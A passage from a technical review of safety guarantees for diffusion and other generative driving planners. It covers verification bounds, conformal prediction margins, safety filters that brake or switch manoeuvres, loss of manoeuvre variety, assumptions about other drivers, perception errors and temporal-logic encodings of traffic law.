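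Any two points inside the boxes keep their relative probability, but the relative probability of two manoeuvres can change. Suppose a plan has 16 waypoints, so the noise has 32 coordinates, and the boxes for left and right have equally probable centres. If the left box extends 0.1 in each direction and the right box extends 0.105, the right box is almost five times as probable ($1.05^{32}$). If the right box extends 0.12, the car goes right more than 300 times as often. The choice of side then depends mostly on which box the verifier was able to enlarge.

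The boxes can also leave out nearly all of the original variety. Even a box that extends one standard deviation either side of zero in each of the 32 coordinates contains about five millionths of the original probability. Giacomarra and colleagues do not report how much of the probability their boxes contained.

### Four small planning tasks

The tests covered a U-shaped maze, a left turn at a crossroads, a course with four obstacles, and a drone flight over a city. They used both diffusion models and single-pass generative adversarial networks (GANs). The table gives the share of samples that obeyed the rule before certification.

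| Task | GAN | GAN with guidance | Diffusion | Diffusion with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8% | 100% | 26% | 87% |
| Left turn | 27% | 72% | 36% | 100% |
| Obstacles | 11% | 96% | 9% | 56% |
| City flight | 47% | 99% | not tested | not tested |

After certification, the share was 100 per cent in all seven cases, as the proof requires. The original models' figures for the left turn were low partly because those models could also go straight on or turn right, which is not a driving error. In the maze and the obstacle course, however, the original models produced collisions even though the training examples contained none.

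To check whether the certified plans were still typical of the original model, the team compared how likely the starting noise of certified and guided samples was under the original distribution. Certified samples were more likely than guided ones in all four GAN tasks but less likely in all three diffusion tasks, although the paper's text says they are as likely or more likely. This measure also cannot detect lost variety, since a generator confined to one small box of very probable noise would score well.

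The planners were small, with plans of 15 to 30 steps and only six denoising steps in the diffusion models. One verification pass took about two minutes for a GAN and two hours for a diffusion model. Enlarging a single diffusion box from 0.01 to 0.1 would take 19 passes, or 38 hours. The city flight was too large for the diffusion method. Once the boxes exist, sampling 200 diffusion plans takes about 2 seconds.

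For a car, the bigger obstacle is that each certificate applies to one fixed input, such as one starting position, while a driving policy receives a new scene with every observation. If the policy replans ten times a second, a two-hour verification pass is 72,000 times too slow, and the boxes computed for one scene give no guarantee for the next. Giacomarra and colleagues say that certificates covering all inputs remain future work. The crossroads test also had no other traffic, only road corners to avoid.

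### Why the limits become too loose

Verifiers are slow partly because the simplest way to bound a network's output is too crude. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a small network might compute $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives a maximum of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two outputs are never positive at the same time.

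CROWN, the method Giacomarra and colleagues used, keeps track of such connections by bounding each unit's output between straight lines. Here the upper lines are $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1. But at $x = 0$ each line is 0.5 above the unit's true output. In a larger network, the next layer's bounds must treat values in that gap as possible, and they add gaps of their own. Exact methods avoid these gaps by considering separately whether each undecided unit is on or off, but $n$ undecided units can produce $2^n$ cases.

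Denoising makes this worse because the verifier has to treat the repeated steps as one very deep network. If each step doubled the overestimate, six steps would multiply it by 64 and twenty steps by about a million. Fewer steps make verification easier but, as the bollard calculation showed, also make it harder for a generator to separate two manoeuvres cleanly.

The largest driving network verified so far appears to be one with 101,888 ReLU units, described in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026). It turns a camera image into a steering command and is not a generative planner. It drove at a constant 20 miles per hour in the CARLA simulator. An earlier paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), verified a driving property for two six-layer image networks using real driving data.

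Ghalan and colleagues made the problem manageable by leaving only one unknown per image. They took a clear image and a foggy image from the same position and considered every blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

They did the same for night and low sun. For each position along the route, CROWN computed how far the steering could drift from its value in clear conditions. The network passed if its average drift stayed below a limit based on the room in the lane.

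The method revealed a weakness that a check at full fog would have missed. On one road, the drift of a network trained only in clear conditions was 69 per cent of the limit in full fog but 101 per cent at 41 per cent fog. The network left its lane in every driving test in fog. The largest network, trained in all four conditions, received a meaningful certificate only for low sun. It also drove successfully in fog and at night, but its drift could have exceeded the limit if the strength of the fog or darkness had varied along the road.

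Even the certificate for low sun does not prove that the car stays in its lane. The limit depends on a constant fitted to earlier test drives, and the calculation uses images recorded in advance, so it does not account for how the car's own errors change its view. For the same number of units, deeper networks also had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide, which is discouraging for planners that run a deep network several times per plan.

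### Conformal prediction

A probabilistic certificate doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. The usual method is conformal prediction, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. It uses a network's past errors to calculate a margin that will contain the next error with a chosen probability, and it works for networks of any size.

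Suppose a network predicts another car's path over the next few seconds. For each of $K$ recorded scenes that played no part in training, an engineer measures the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions. If $\delta$ is the allowed failure rate, the margin is the $p$-th smallest of these errors, where

$$p = \big\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \big\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scenes and a target of 95 per cent, $p$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, a planner that allows for the other car being up to 1.2 metres from its predicted path will have allowed for enough at least 95 per cent of the time.

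If the new scene is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 99 old errors and itself. For 95 of those 100 ranks, the new error is no larger than the margin.

The rule also sets a minimum amount of data. If $p$ is larger than $K$, there is no error to choose and the margin is infinite. To avoid this, $K$ must be at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$:

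| Allowed failure rate | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |

With the minimum number of scenes, the margin is the largest error in the data, so one strange scene can make it too wide to be useful. Even a failure rate of one in a million would allow a failure every 28 hours on average if it applies to each plan and the car makes ten plans a second, though not every failure would cause a crash.

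The 95 per cent is also an average over possible sets of calibration scenes. With 99 scenes, about one set in ten would happen to contain mostly small errors and would give a margin that works less than 92 per cent of the time. Setting the margin at the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th gives about 96 per cent confidence that it works at least 95 per cent of the time.

### Conformal margins in planners

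*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* applies conformal prediction to a diffusion model that predicts trajectories. It computes a region around the predictions that contains the true trajectory with a chosen probability, and adds a term to the training loss that encourages more reliable predictions. The region may still overlap obstacles, so a planner has to check for them.

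*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) includes that check in a parking planner that works from images. One network predicts how the vehicle would move under each candidate plan, and another marks the obstacles. For each calibration run, the team records the largest scaled error at any point in the plan, so one margin covers the whole plan. The planner then keeps only manoeuvres that clear obstacles by at least that margin and leave room to stop. Like DualShield, it does not use a trained diffusion policy.

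In 288 simulated parking trials, the system never broke a constraint. With a tractor and trailer, it succeeded in 82.3 per cent of trials and was never unsafe, while the same planner without the shield succeeded in 60.4 per cent and was unsafe in 34.4 per cent.

These results are stronger than the guarantee behind them. The margin covers errors in the predicted motion but not obstacles that the second network fails to mark. The guarantee also holds only if the obstacles stay still and the vehicle carries out the whole plan without replanning.

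Kim and colleagues also state that the guarantee does not hold for all the candidates at once. If the planner considers 2,000 candidates and the prediction is outside the margin for 5 per cent of them, 100 candidates have bad predictions. A search for the best-looking plan may favour those candidates, because a wrong prediction can make a dangerous plan look good.

### When the car changes other people's behaviour

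The rank argument in the proof works only if the old and new scenes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Scenes recorded under one driving policy and scenes encountered under another may not be exchangeable, because other people react to how the car drives.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but may behave differently if the car accelerates. Errors measured with the slow car are therefore a poor guide to errors with the faster one. The problem is also circular, since a new margin changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour, which then requires another margin.

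The simplest fix is to repeat the calibration until the behaviour settles. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) tested this with simulated vehicles that avoid one another. With three vehicles and an allowed failure rate of 10 per cent, a margin calibrated once failed to contain the true position 40.4 per cent of the time. After four rounds of retraining the predictor and recalibrating, the failure rate fell to 7.1 per cent, and the share of successful runs rose from 88.5 to 97 per cent.

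With two vehicles, the margin calibrated once was instead too wide. It failed only 0.3 per cent of the time, against an allowed 15 per cent, and some runs ended with the vehicles stuck. Repeated calibration raised the success rate from 90.5 to 97 per cent, but collisions also rose from zero to 1.5 per cent.

Binny and Dixit's guarantee holds only once the behaviour has settled, which may not happen. When they recalibrated in the three-vehicle test without retraining the predictor, the margins seemed to stabilise and then began to change again.

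Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee after every update. They limit how far other people's paths can shift when the car changes its plan, and add that distance to the margin. If the old margin is $r_{\text{old}}$ and new data support a smaller margin $q$, the next one is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how strongly a change in the margin affects other people, through the car's plan. With an old margin of 2 metres, new data that support 1 metre and $\kappa = 0.6$, the next margin is 1.375 metres. The car then collects new data and repeats the calculation.

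In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, this method kept the pedestrian's path inside the margin at the target rate of 90 per cent while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres. When the team recalibrated without the extra distance, the margin almost never contained the path in the early rounds. In a second test with small drones, every method avoided all collisions, probably because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions.

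The proof assumes that other people's responses change gradually with the car's actions, but a pedestrian deciding whether to step out or wait may not respond gradually. The formula above also assumes that the car's plan changes gradually with the margin, which would not be true of a multimodal planner that switches from passing on the left to passing on the right.

Other repairs give weaker or different guarantees. *When Environments Shift* (2026) handles changes such as denser traffic or poorer visibility by generating calibration data with a diffusion model and allowing for that model's errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that another method, AdaptNC, adjusts its margins during use but guarantees only the long-run average failure rate. A car could meet that average while failing repeatedly at one difficult junction.

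Recalibrating after each policy update also multiplies the data needed. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 runs per round for their 90 per cent target. Their formula, which allows for unlucky calibration data, would require about 1.5 trillion runs per round for a target of one failure in a million. A sharper formula would reduce this to about three million, but the car would still have to collect those runs again each time its policy changed.

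## How much flexibility survives a safety correction

Every safety correction removes some behaviour, but the approaches described so far differ in how much harmless behaviour they remove along with the dangerous behaviour. A corrected car may stop making progress, for example by staying behind the parked van long after the road has cleared. The correction may keep repairing a path on the blocked side of an obstacle when the other side is open. It may also push the car into a position that no driver in the training data occupied, such as halfway across the centre line, so that the policy's next plan is worse than the one the filter corrected.

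Researchers have measured all three losses, but mostly on robots.

### Braking along the planned path

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a safety filter pushes a robot arm away from its training data. Their path-consistent filter, PACS, changes only the speed at which the arm follows the path that a diffusion or flow-matching policy has chosen.

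PACS first turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth trajectory. It then checks that trajectory up to a thousand times a second, accounting for every position that nearby people and objects could reach. The check is like Pek and Althoff's, except that PACS's only fallback is to stop along the planned path. Althoff co-authored both methods.

The team tested PACS on three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table.

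| Controller | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original controller, no safety checks | 91% |
| PACS with its checks switched off | 70% |
| Control barrier filter, no contact allowed | 4% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 72% |

According to the paper's summary, PACS achieved up to 68 per cent more task success than barrier filters. That figure is the difference in percentage points (72 minus 4), and in relative terms PACS succeeded 18 times as often. But the 72 per cent comes from the version of PACS that allows gentle contact, which the barrier filter had to avoid. When PACS also had to avoid such contact, its lead was 65 points.

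Braking had almost no effect on the success rate, since PACS succeeded about as often with its checks on as with them off. The drop from 91 to 70 per cent came from the way PACS executes actions, probably from small errors in converting hand movements into joint movements.

On a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space, PACS succeeded in 80 per cent of 30 attempts and the barrier filter in 43 per cent. The barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region that the demonstrations covered, and the policy struggled to recover. PACS also beat the barrier filter in simulation, by a wider margin, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

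These results may not carry over fully to cars. Römer and colleagues left velocity out of the policy's input so that the input would be the same whether the robot moved slowly or quickly. Driving policies often receive the speeds of nearby vehicles, and traffic keeps moving while the car brakes, so braking can produce an unfamiliar scene even if the car stays on its path. PACS also treats a stationary arm as safe, which would be a poor assumption for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. If an obstacle never moves, the robot can only wait in front of it, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

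### Path-consistent braking in a driving planner

*PC-Diffuser* applies the idea to Diffusion Planner. At each denoising step, it simulates a car following the network's current estimate of the finished plan. It keeps the steering and changes the speed wherever a barrier condition requires it. Then it adds noise to the corrected plan and lets the network continue denoising, so that the rest of the plan can adapt to the new speed.

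The team tested it in nuPlan with reactive traffic, on the 68 Val14 scenes in which Diffusion Planner had crashed.

| Planner | Collision rate | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| With collision guidance | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| With SafeDiffuser, best of three variants | 78.6% | 0.15 |
| With barrier-based predictive control | 79.3% | 0.10 |
| With one path-consistent correction at the end | 16.9% | 0.47 |
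| PC-Diffuser, correcting at every step | 10.3% | 0.59 |

The test used only scenes in which the original planner always crashed, so almost any change to the planner would look like an improvement. The other methods, which suggest how large this effect is, prevented at most about a quarter of the crashes, while PC-Diffuser prevented nine in ten. Replacing the simulated car with a purely geometric adjustment doubled the collision rate to 21.3 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from correcting a motion that a car could follow.

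PC-Diffuser also raised the score on all of Val14 from 0.83 to 0.88, and on Test14-hard from 0.69 to 0.78. The crash scenes make up about 7 per cent of Val14, so their rise from 0 to 0.59 accounts for roughly 0.04 of the 0.05 gain, and the average score in the other scenes hardly changed. Since the score includes progress, this is good indirect evidence that the filter did not slow the car needlessly.

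One reason is that PC-Diffuser ignores vehicles whose predicted paths stay well clear of the car's. When it considered every vehicle, its score in the crash scenes fell from 0.59 to 0.47. The main drawback is computing time. Correcting at every step takes five times as long as ordinary planning and allows only two plans a second, while a single correction at the end takes 1.5 times as long.

### When only a swerve would help

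In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) object that braking along a path gives the robot no alternative when it has to leave that path. For a car, the objection matters most at high speed. Suppose the tyres can provide 6 m/s² in any direction, and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to clear an obstacle. This takes $\sqrt{2\times2/6}$, or about 0.82 seconds, at any speed, so the distance the car travels forward in that time grows in proportion to its speed, whereas its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed.

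| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 2.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 8.2 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.8 m | 12.2 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 16.3 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75.0 m | 24.5 m |

These distances ignore reaction time and assume that the space beside the obstacle is free. A car that can only brake is at little disadvantage at town speeds, but on a motorway it needs three times as much room as one that can steer around the obstacle.

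If a filter plans for everything that other road users could do, as PACS does, this limitation reduces the car's progress rather than its safety. At 30 m/s, the car would have to slow down for anything that might enter its path within 75 metres, even if steering around it would be safe.

The limitation can cause a crash if the filter relies on predictions. Suppose the filter fails to predict that a pedestrian will step out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Even with full braking, the car would hit the pedestrian at 6.7 m/s, but swerving could avoid the collision.

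PC-Diffuser relies on predictions when other vehicles are moving, and its proof is weakest in those cases. The proof that some permitted speed always exists assumes that the barrier value stops falling once the automated car stops. This holds only if the other vehicle is also stationary. If an oncoming car approaches in the same lane at 10 m/s, the gap keeps closing at 10 m/s after the automated car has stopped. The formula has no term for the other car's motion.

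The proof also allows the speed to drop instantly by any amount. With a decay rate of 1 per second and no extra margin, the barrier condition would let the car in the braking example hold 15 m/s until it was 15 metres from the stopped car, although it needs 18.75 metres to stop.

The test results are more favourable to braking. Changing only the speed prevented a crash in about 61 of the 68 scenes. The team attributes the remaining collisions to simulated vehicles that closed in on the car from all sides. However, nuPlan's car-following traffic probably produces few sudden swerves or other emergencies that the car would have to steer to avoid.

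Steering also carries risks. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the barrier-based predictive controller avoided a collision by moving into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then turned. For a car, Pek and Althoff's order of braking first and swerving second seems better than either option alone.

### Changing the manoeuvre before repairing the path

If a car's chosen route stays closed, braking does not help and the planner has to switch manoeuvres. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, none of which involved cars.

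Latent Barrier Steering uses a flow-matching planner in which a latent, a list of two or four numbers, determines the route. The planner is trained so that similar latents give similar routes. When a new obstacle appears, the method adjusts the latent in up to 20 small steps to increase the smallest clearance along the route. A barrier correction then repairs whatever is still unsafe.

The team trained each planner on demonstrations of several routes to the same goal, then added obstacles in three layouts. The first left a demonstrated route open, the second blocked every demonstrated route but left a gap between them, and the third partly obstructed them all. SafeDiffuser, SafeFlow and SafeFlowMatcher kept at least 98 per cent of paths safe in every test, but reached the goal in only 0 to 53 per cent of episodes. Latent Barrier Steering kept all its paths safe and reached the goal in 82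 to 100 per cent of episodes.

It also needed the least correction in seven of the nine tests, by the team's measure of correction effort. In the other two, at least one competing method needed less but rarely or never reached the goal. In point navigation with one route open, its correction effort was 0.04, compared with at least 1.08 for the other methods.

In the layout with a gap between the demonstrated routes, the only safe route was a blend, and Latent Barrier Steering found it in 90 to 100 per cent of episodes. In the bollard example, blending two good manoeuvres produced a crash. A planner that never produced blended plans would fail in the gap layout, so it is better to check such plans than to exclude them all.

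These success rates are weak evidence for how the method would perform in other layouts, because each test kept the start, goal and obstacles fixed and varied only the random noise. Adjusting the latent also took 0.35 to 4.5 seconds. A car at 15 m/s would travel 5 to 68 metres in that time, and other vehicles would move too.

Drawing more samples did not achieve the same result. When Zhang and colleagues drew up to 64 random latents, kept the one with the most clearance and then repaired its path, the robot reached the goal in at most 48 per cent of episodes. This is weak evidence against choosing among sampled plans in general, because the test used the layout that obstructed every demonstrated route, and choosing by clearance alone favours overly cautious plans. A system that discarded unsafe plans and then chose the remaining plan that made the most progress might do better.

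Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, tested a change of manoeuvre in simulated car parking. Their policy is not a diffusion model but a mixture of four policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for each parking space. An ordinary predictive filter looks for the safe trajectory closest to the policy's preferred plan. Theirs looks for the safe trajectory $x$ that is most probable under the whole mixture, by minimising

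$$-\log \sum_m \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\ \mu_m, \Sigma_m)$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the weight of manoeuvre $m$, $\mu_m$ is its planned trajectory and $\Sigma_m$ describes how far a trajectory may plausibly vary around that plan.

Suppose a policy gives 80 per cent weight to passing the bollard 2 metres to the left and 20 per cent to passing it 2 metres to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Roadworks then close the left side and the first metre on the right. A filter that stays as close as possible to the preferred plan picks the edge of the roadworks, 1 metre to the right of the bollard. The mixture filter picks 2 metres to the right, because the policy already has a good plan there.

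When a wall blocked the preferred side of the car park, the ordinary filter failed to park in all 50 runs. It stayed safe but stopped near the wall. The mixture filter parked successfully in 98 of 100 runs with a one-second lookahead and 99 of 100 with a two-second lookahead, where half of the runs included the wall. It never collided. A third filter corrected each of the four plans separately and chose the one with the best short-term reward, but it also sometimes stopped.

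Parking in any of the four spaces counted as success, so the filter could solve the problem by choosing a different space. On a road, the alternative manoeuvre would also have to lead where the passenger wants to go. The obstacles in the test were stationary. The optimiser finds a good local solution, which may not be the best one overall.

### Correcting only the next step

*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeStreamingFlow, a planner that generates states one at a time, in the order the vehicle will reach them. A barrier filter corrects only the next command instead of repairing the whole plan, and the planner continues from the resulting state.

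This saves a lot of computation. For a 384-step path through a large maze, SafeStreamingFlow solves 384 small optimisation problems, while a method that corrects every waypoint at each of 256 sampling steps solves about 98,000. SafeStreamingFlow generated the path in 3.5 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds for the methods that correct whole plans.

The difference was much larger for a simulated hopping robot, which needs a new action at every moment. SafeStreamingFlow took 7 milliseconds per action, while the other safe planners took 818 to 1,012. It also never broke the height limit in 100 runs, while the others broke it in 60 to 99 per cent of runs. Their plans all respected the limit, but the robot broke it because it did not follow them exactly.

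The filter took little away from the planner's ability to reach its goal:

| Simulated test | Reached goal, no filter | Reached goal, with filter | Reached goal safely, no filter | Reached goal safely, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 100% | 98% | 55% | 98% |
| Medium maze | 94% | 95% | 53% | 95% |
| Large maze | 91% | 88% | 43% | 88% |
| Warehouse | 54% | 51% | 41% | 51% |

The team also tested small racing cars in simulation, but there the planner generated the whole trajectory in advance, so the filter corrected the plan and not the moving car. On one track, the filter cut the share of runs that entered a forbidden area from 97 to 20 per cent. The remaining violations occurred because the plans passed 6 to 12 centimetres from the obstacle and the car strayed from them by about 17 centimetres. On the other track, there were no violations with or without the filter.

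The formal guarantee is incomplete. Jang and colleagues did not prove that a permitted command always exists, and in the large maze the filter occasionally found none. For the racing cars, they left out the barrier condition's term for how the car would move without a command, so the theorem does not cover that version.

One of their other experiments helps to explain why some policies cope badly with corrections. A network that received its own velocity learned to predict the next position by continuing in the same direction, and made almost no use of the goal. It had a lower training error than a version whose position predictor received no velocity, but in the large maze it reached the goal in only 6 per cent of closed-loop runs, compared with 90 per cent for the other version. This comparison used no safety filter, but ordinary deviations from the plan were enough to make the network's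 predictions go wrong. The result supports Römer and colleagues' decision to leave velocity out of their policy's inputs.

### Training a policy to recover from corrections

Huang and colleagues change the training data instead of the filter. They collect demonstrations that complete the same task in different ways, including curved paths and paths shifted left or right. They keep the total number of demonstrations the same, so more variety means fewer repetitions. When a filter later pushes the robot off its usual path, the policy is more likely to have seen a similar position.

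On a real robot arm, this approach completed the task safely in up to 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 per cent for the nominal policies. It also did better than training on repeated standard demonstrations for both models tested. A varied policy can therefore lose less when a filter intervenes.

The team's mathematical argument adds little to these results. It shows that mixing in demonstrations closer to the states a filter produces brings the training data closer to those states. But it treats those states as fixed, whereas retraining the policy changes when and how the filter intervenes.

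For cars, the equivalent would be recordings of drivers recovering from unusual speeds and lane positions. Engineers could produce many of them in simulation, but none of these experiments shows whether that would work on the road.

### Counting manoeuvres before and after

None of these six studies compares the variety of a policy's manoeuvres before and after correction. Success rates don't measure this variety, because a planner that always passes on the right can score as well as one that passes on either side.

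Jang and colleagues came closest to measuring how much flexibility survives a safety correction. They generated 50 plans from one start to one goal and found that 43 passed a wall on one side and 7 on the other. But they did this without the safety filter and did not report a count with it. The planner also produced only one plan unless its starting position was varied slightly at random.

Jun and Joa's work suggests a suitable measure. They limit the reward a filter can lose by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original policy chooses manoeuvre $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the corrected one chooses it with probability $q_i$, the divergence is

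$$D = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose a policy passes an obstacle on the left 60 per cent of the time, passes on the right 30 per cent and waits 10 per cent. Then the left side closes.

| Correction | Left | Right | Wait | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard unsafe plans and sample again | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Always choose the likeliest safe manoeuvre | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
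| Brake along the planned path | 0% | 30% | 70% | 1.36 |

Any correction that rules out the left side has a divergence of at least 0.92, so only the amount above that is avoidable. Braking changes the policy most in this example, because it turns every plan to pass on the left into a plan to wait.

Jun and Joa's bound does not provide such a comparison, because it applies to continuous trajectories and assumes a finite divergence. If a filter always returns one exact trajectory while the original policy spreads its probability over a continuous range, the divergence is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the lost reward. Grouping trajectories into manoeuvres before computing the divergence avoids this problem.

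A test of this kind would need scenes in which the original policy produces several manoeuvres, because a filter cannot preserve variety that the policy lacks. Such scenes may be hard to find, given DiffusionDrive's low diversity score on recorded driving.

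## Whether the assumptions and rules behind a proof match the road

A filter that leaves every safe manoeuvre untouched can still let the car crash if another driver does something the model doesn't cover. It can also let the car drive unacceptably without crashing if the designers left the relevant rule out of the specification.

### Limits on what other drivers do

A proof about traffic has to assume limits on what other drivers will do. The following-distance formula, for example, assumes a maximum braking rate for the car in front.

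IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, sets out which limits designers have to consider. It calls them reasonably foreseeable assumptions and groups them by driving situation. Typical examples are:

- how hard a vehicle ahead may brake;
- how long the driver behind takes to respond, and how hard that driver then brakes at the least;
- how quickly a vehicle alongside may move sideways;
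- how fast a road user hidden behind a building or a parked van may emerge.

The standard gives no numbers, so one company can assume that cars ahead brake at up to 6 m/s², another can assume 10 m/s², and both can comply. Compliance shows that a designer has considered an assumption, but drivers may still violate it.

Road engineers have measured some of these quantities for other reasons. Fambro, Fitzpatrick and Koppa (1997), in *Determination of Stopping Sight Distances*, tested how drivers brake for an unexpected object. About 90 per cent braked harder than 3.4 m/s², and most braked harder than 4.5 m/s². A proof that assumes the driver behind brakes at 3.4 m/s² or more would not have covered about one driver in ten. Cars have better brakes now, but the drivers in the study often braked much less hard than their brakes allowed.

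A proof also cannot safely assume that drivers obey speed limits. About half of cars on 30 mph roads in Great Britain exceeded the limit in 2022, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Vehicle Speed Compliance Statistics for Great Britain*. The speeds were measured where traffic flows freely, so the share may be lower near junctions and bends. Even so, a proof that covers only drivers within the limit would leave out a large part of ordinary traffic unless its designers added an allowance for speeding.

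A driver outside the limits does not necessarily cause a crash. If one driver in ten brakes too gently, and the automated car has to brake fully just after one merge in 10,000, the two coincide about once in 100,000 merges, provided they are independent. They may not be, because heavy rain makes sudden stops more likely and also makes everyone brake more gently.

### Wider limits leave fewer moves

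A safety proof covers more drivers if the designer assumes worse driving, but the automated car then has to leave more room. Suppose an automated car at 20 m/s is about to move into the next lane, ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. If the automated car had to brake at 8 m/s² immediately after the lane change, the driver behind would need enough room to stop without hitting it. The following-distance formula gives that distance, assuming here that the driver behind holds a steady speed until responding.

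Suppose also that the gaps in the next lane follow an exponential distribution with an average of 80 metres. The last column does not include the room needed in front.

| Response time assumed | Braking assumed | Room needed behind | Gaps long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 40 m | 61% |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 52 m | 52% |
| 1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 69 m | 42% |
| 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 129 m | 20% |

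The last row uses values that cover most drivers, which Fambro and his co-authors recommended for designing roads. With them, the car can use only a third as many gaps as in the first row. A multimodal policy may still propose merging, but sampling more plans doesn't help when the gap is too short. The checker will reject most plans to merge, and the car will mostly wait.

The same trade-off applies to road users the car cannot see. Suppose an automated car at a blind junction can see 40 metres along the road it wants to cross and needs 2.5 seconds to clear it. A hidden car doing 30 mph would take 3 seconds to arrive, so the automated car may go. At 40 mph the hidden car would arrive in 2.2 seconds, so the automated car has to creep forward until it can see about 45 metres. Allowing for the speeding driver causes little delay here because the automated car can creep forward. Where a wall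 or a parked lorry prevents that, allowing for the higher speed could leave the car stuck.

Limits can also change during a drive. For example, when Pek and Althoff's checker detects that a driver has broken a traffic rule, it widens its prediction for that driver. This keeps the margins around other drivers small, but it doesn't help when a driver's first violation is dangerous.

### Errors in position and speed

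A barrier condition uses the positions and speeds of nearby objects, and the car has only estimates of these. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how much stricter the condition must be. They assume that the true state lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the estimate $\hat{x}$, and require

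$$\nabla h(\hat{x})\cdot\big(f(\hat{x}) + g(\hat{x})u\big) - \varepsilon\,\big(a + b\,\lVert u\rVert\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(\hat{x})\big)$$

This is the ordinary barrier condition with an extra term subtracted. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. If those terms change slowly, an error in the estimated state matters little. The extra term also grows with the size of the command $u$, because an error in the estimated state makes the effect of a strong command on the barrier harder to predict. Any command that satisfies the stricter condition at the estimated state also satisfies the original one at the true state.

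In the braking example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s and measures a gap of 25 metres. With perfect measurements, it has to brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. If the true gap could be 1 metre shorter, the minimum rises to 3.9 m/s², and with a possible error of 5 metres it rises to 5.5 m/s². With a possible error of 6.25 metres, the car has to brake at its maximum of 6 m/s². If the possible error is any larger, no command satisfies the condition, although the true gap may be safe.

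Measurement errors often grow with distance. For a pair of cameras that judges depth by comparing two images, the error grows with the square of the distance, so an error of 1 metre at 25 metres becomes 16 metres at 100. A car that needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s has 25 metres to spare if it sees an obstacle 100 metres ahead, and the possible error is almost two-thirds of that margin.

Dean and her co-authors tested their method on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, not on a car in traffic. Their condition shows how large an error a controller can tolerate, which helps in choosing where to collect training data. It cannot show that a detector's errors stay that small in snow or glare. A margin from conformal prediction would cover, say, 95 per cent of errors, not all of them.

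### Traffic law in temporal logic

Accurate predictions and measurements only help the car follow the rule its designers wrote. Most proofs so far have used a version of "do not collide", but the law requires much more.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated part of German motorway law into formulas that a computer can check. They drew on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, because the regulations alone were not precise enough. They applied the formulas to recorded motorway traffic.

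Following distance shows why the court decisions matter. German law requires a gap that would, as a rule, let a driver stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A formula has no equivalent of "as a rule", so its writers have to spell out the exceptions. When another driver cuts in, for instance, the gap is suddenly too short through no fault of the car behind. In simplified form, their rule is

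$$\Box\big(\text{ahead} \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{recent cut-in} \;\to\; d \ge d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

where $\Box$ without a time range covers the whole drive and $d$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The car has a short time after a cut-in to restore the gap. Without this exception, every cut-in would put the automated car in breach of the law, and a filter might respond by braking hard on a motorway.

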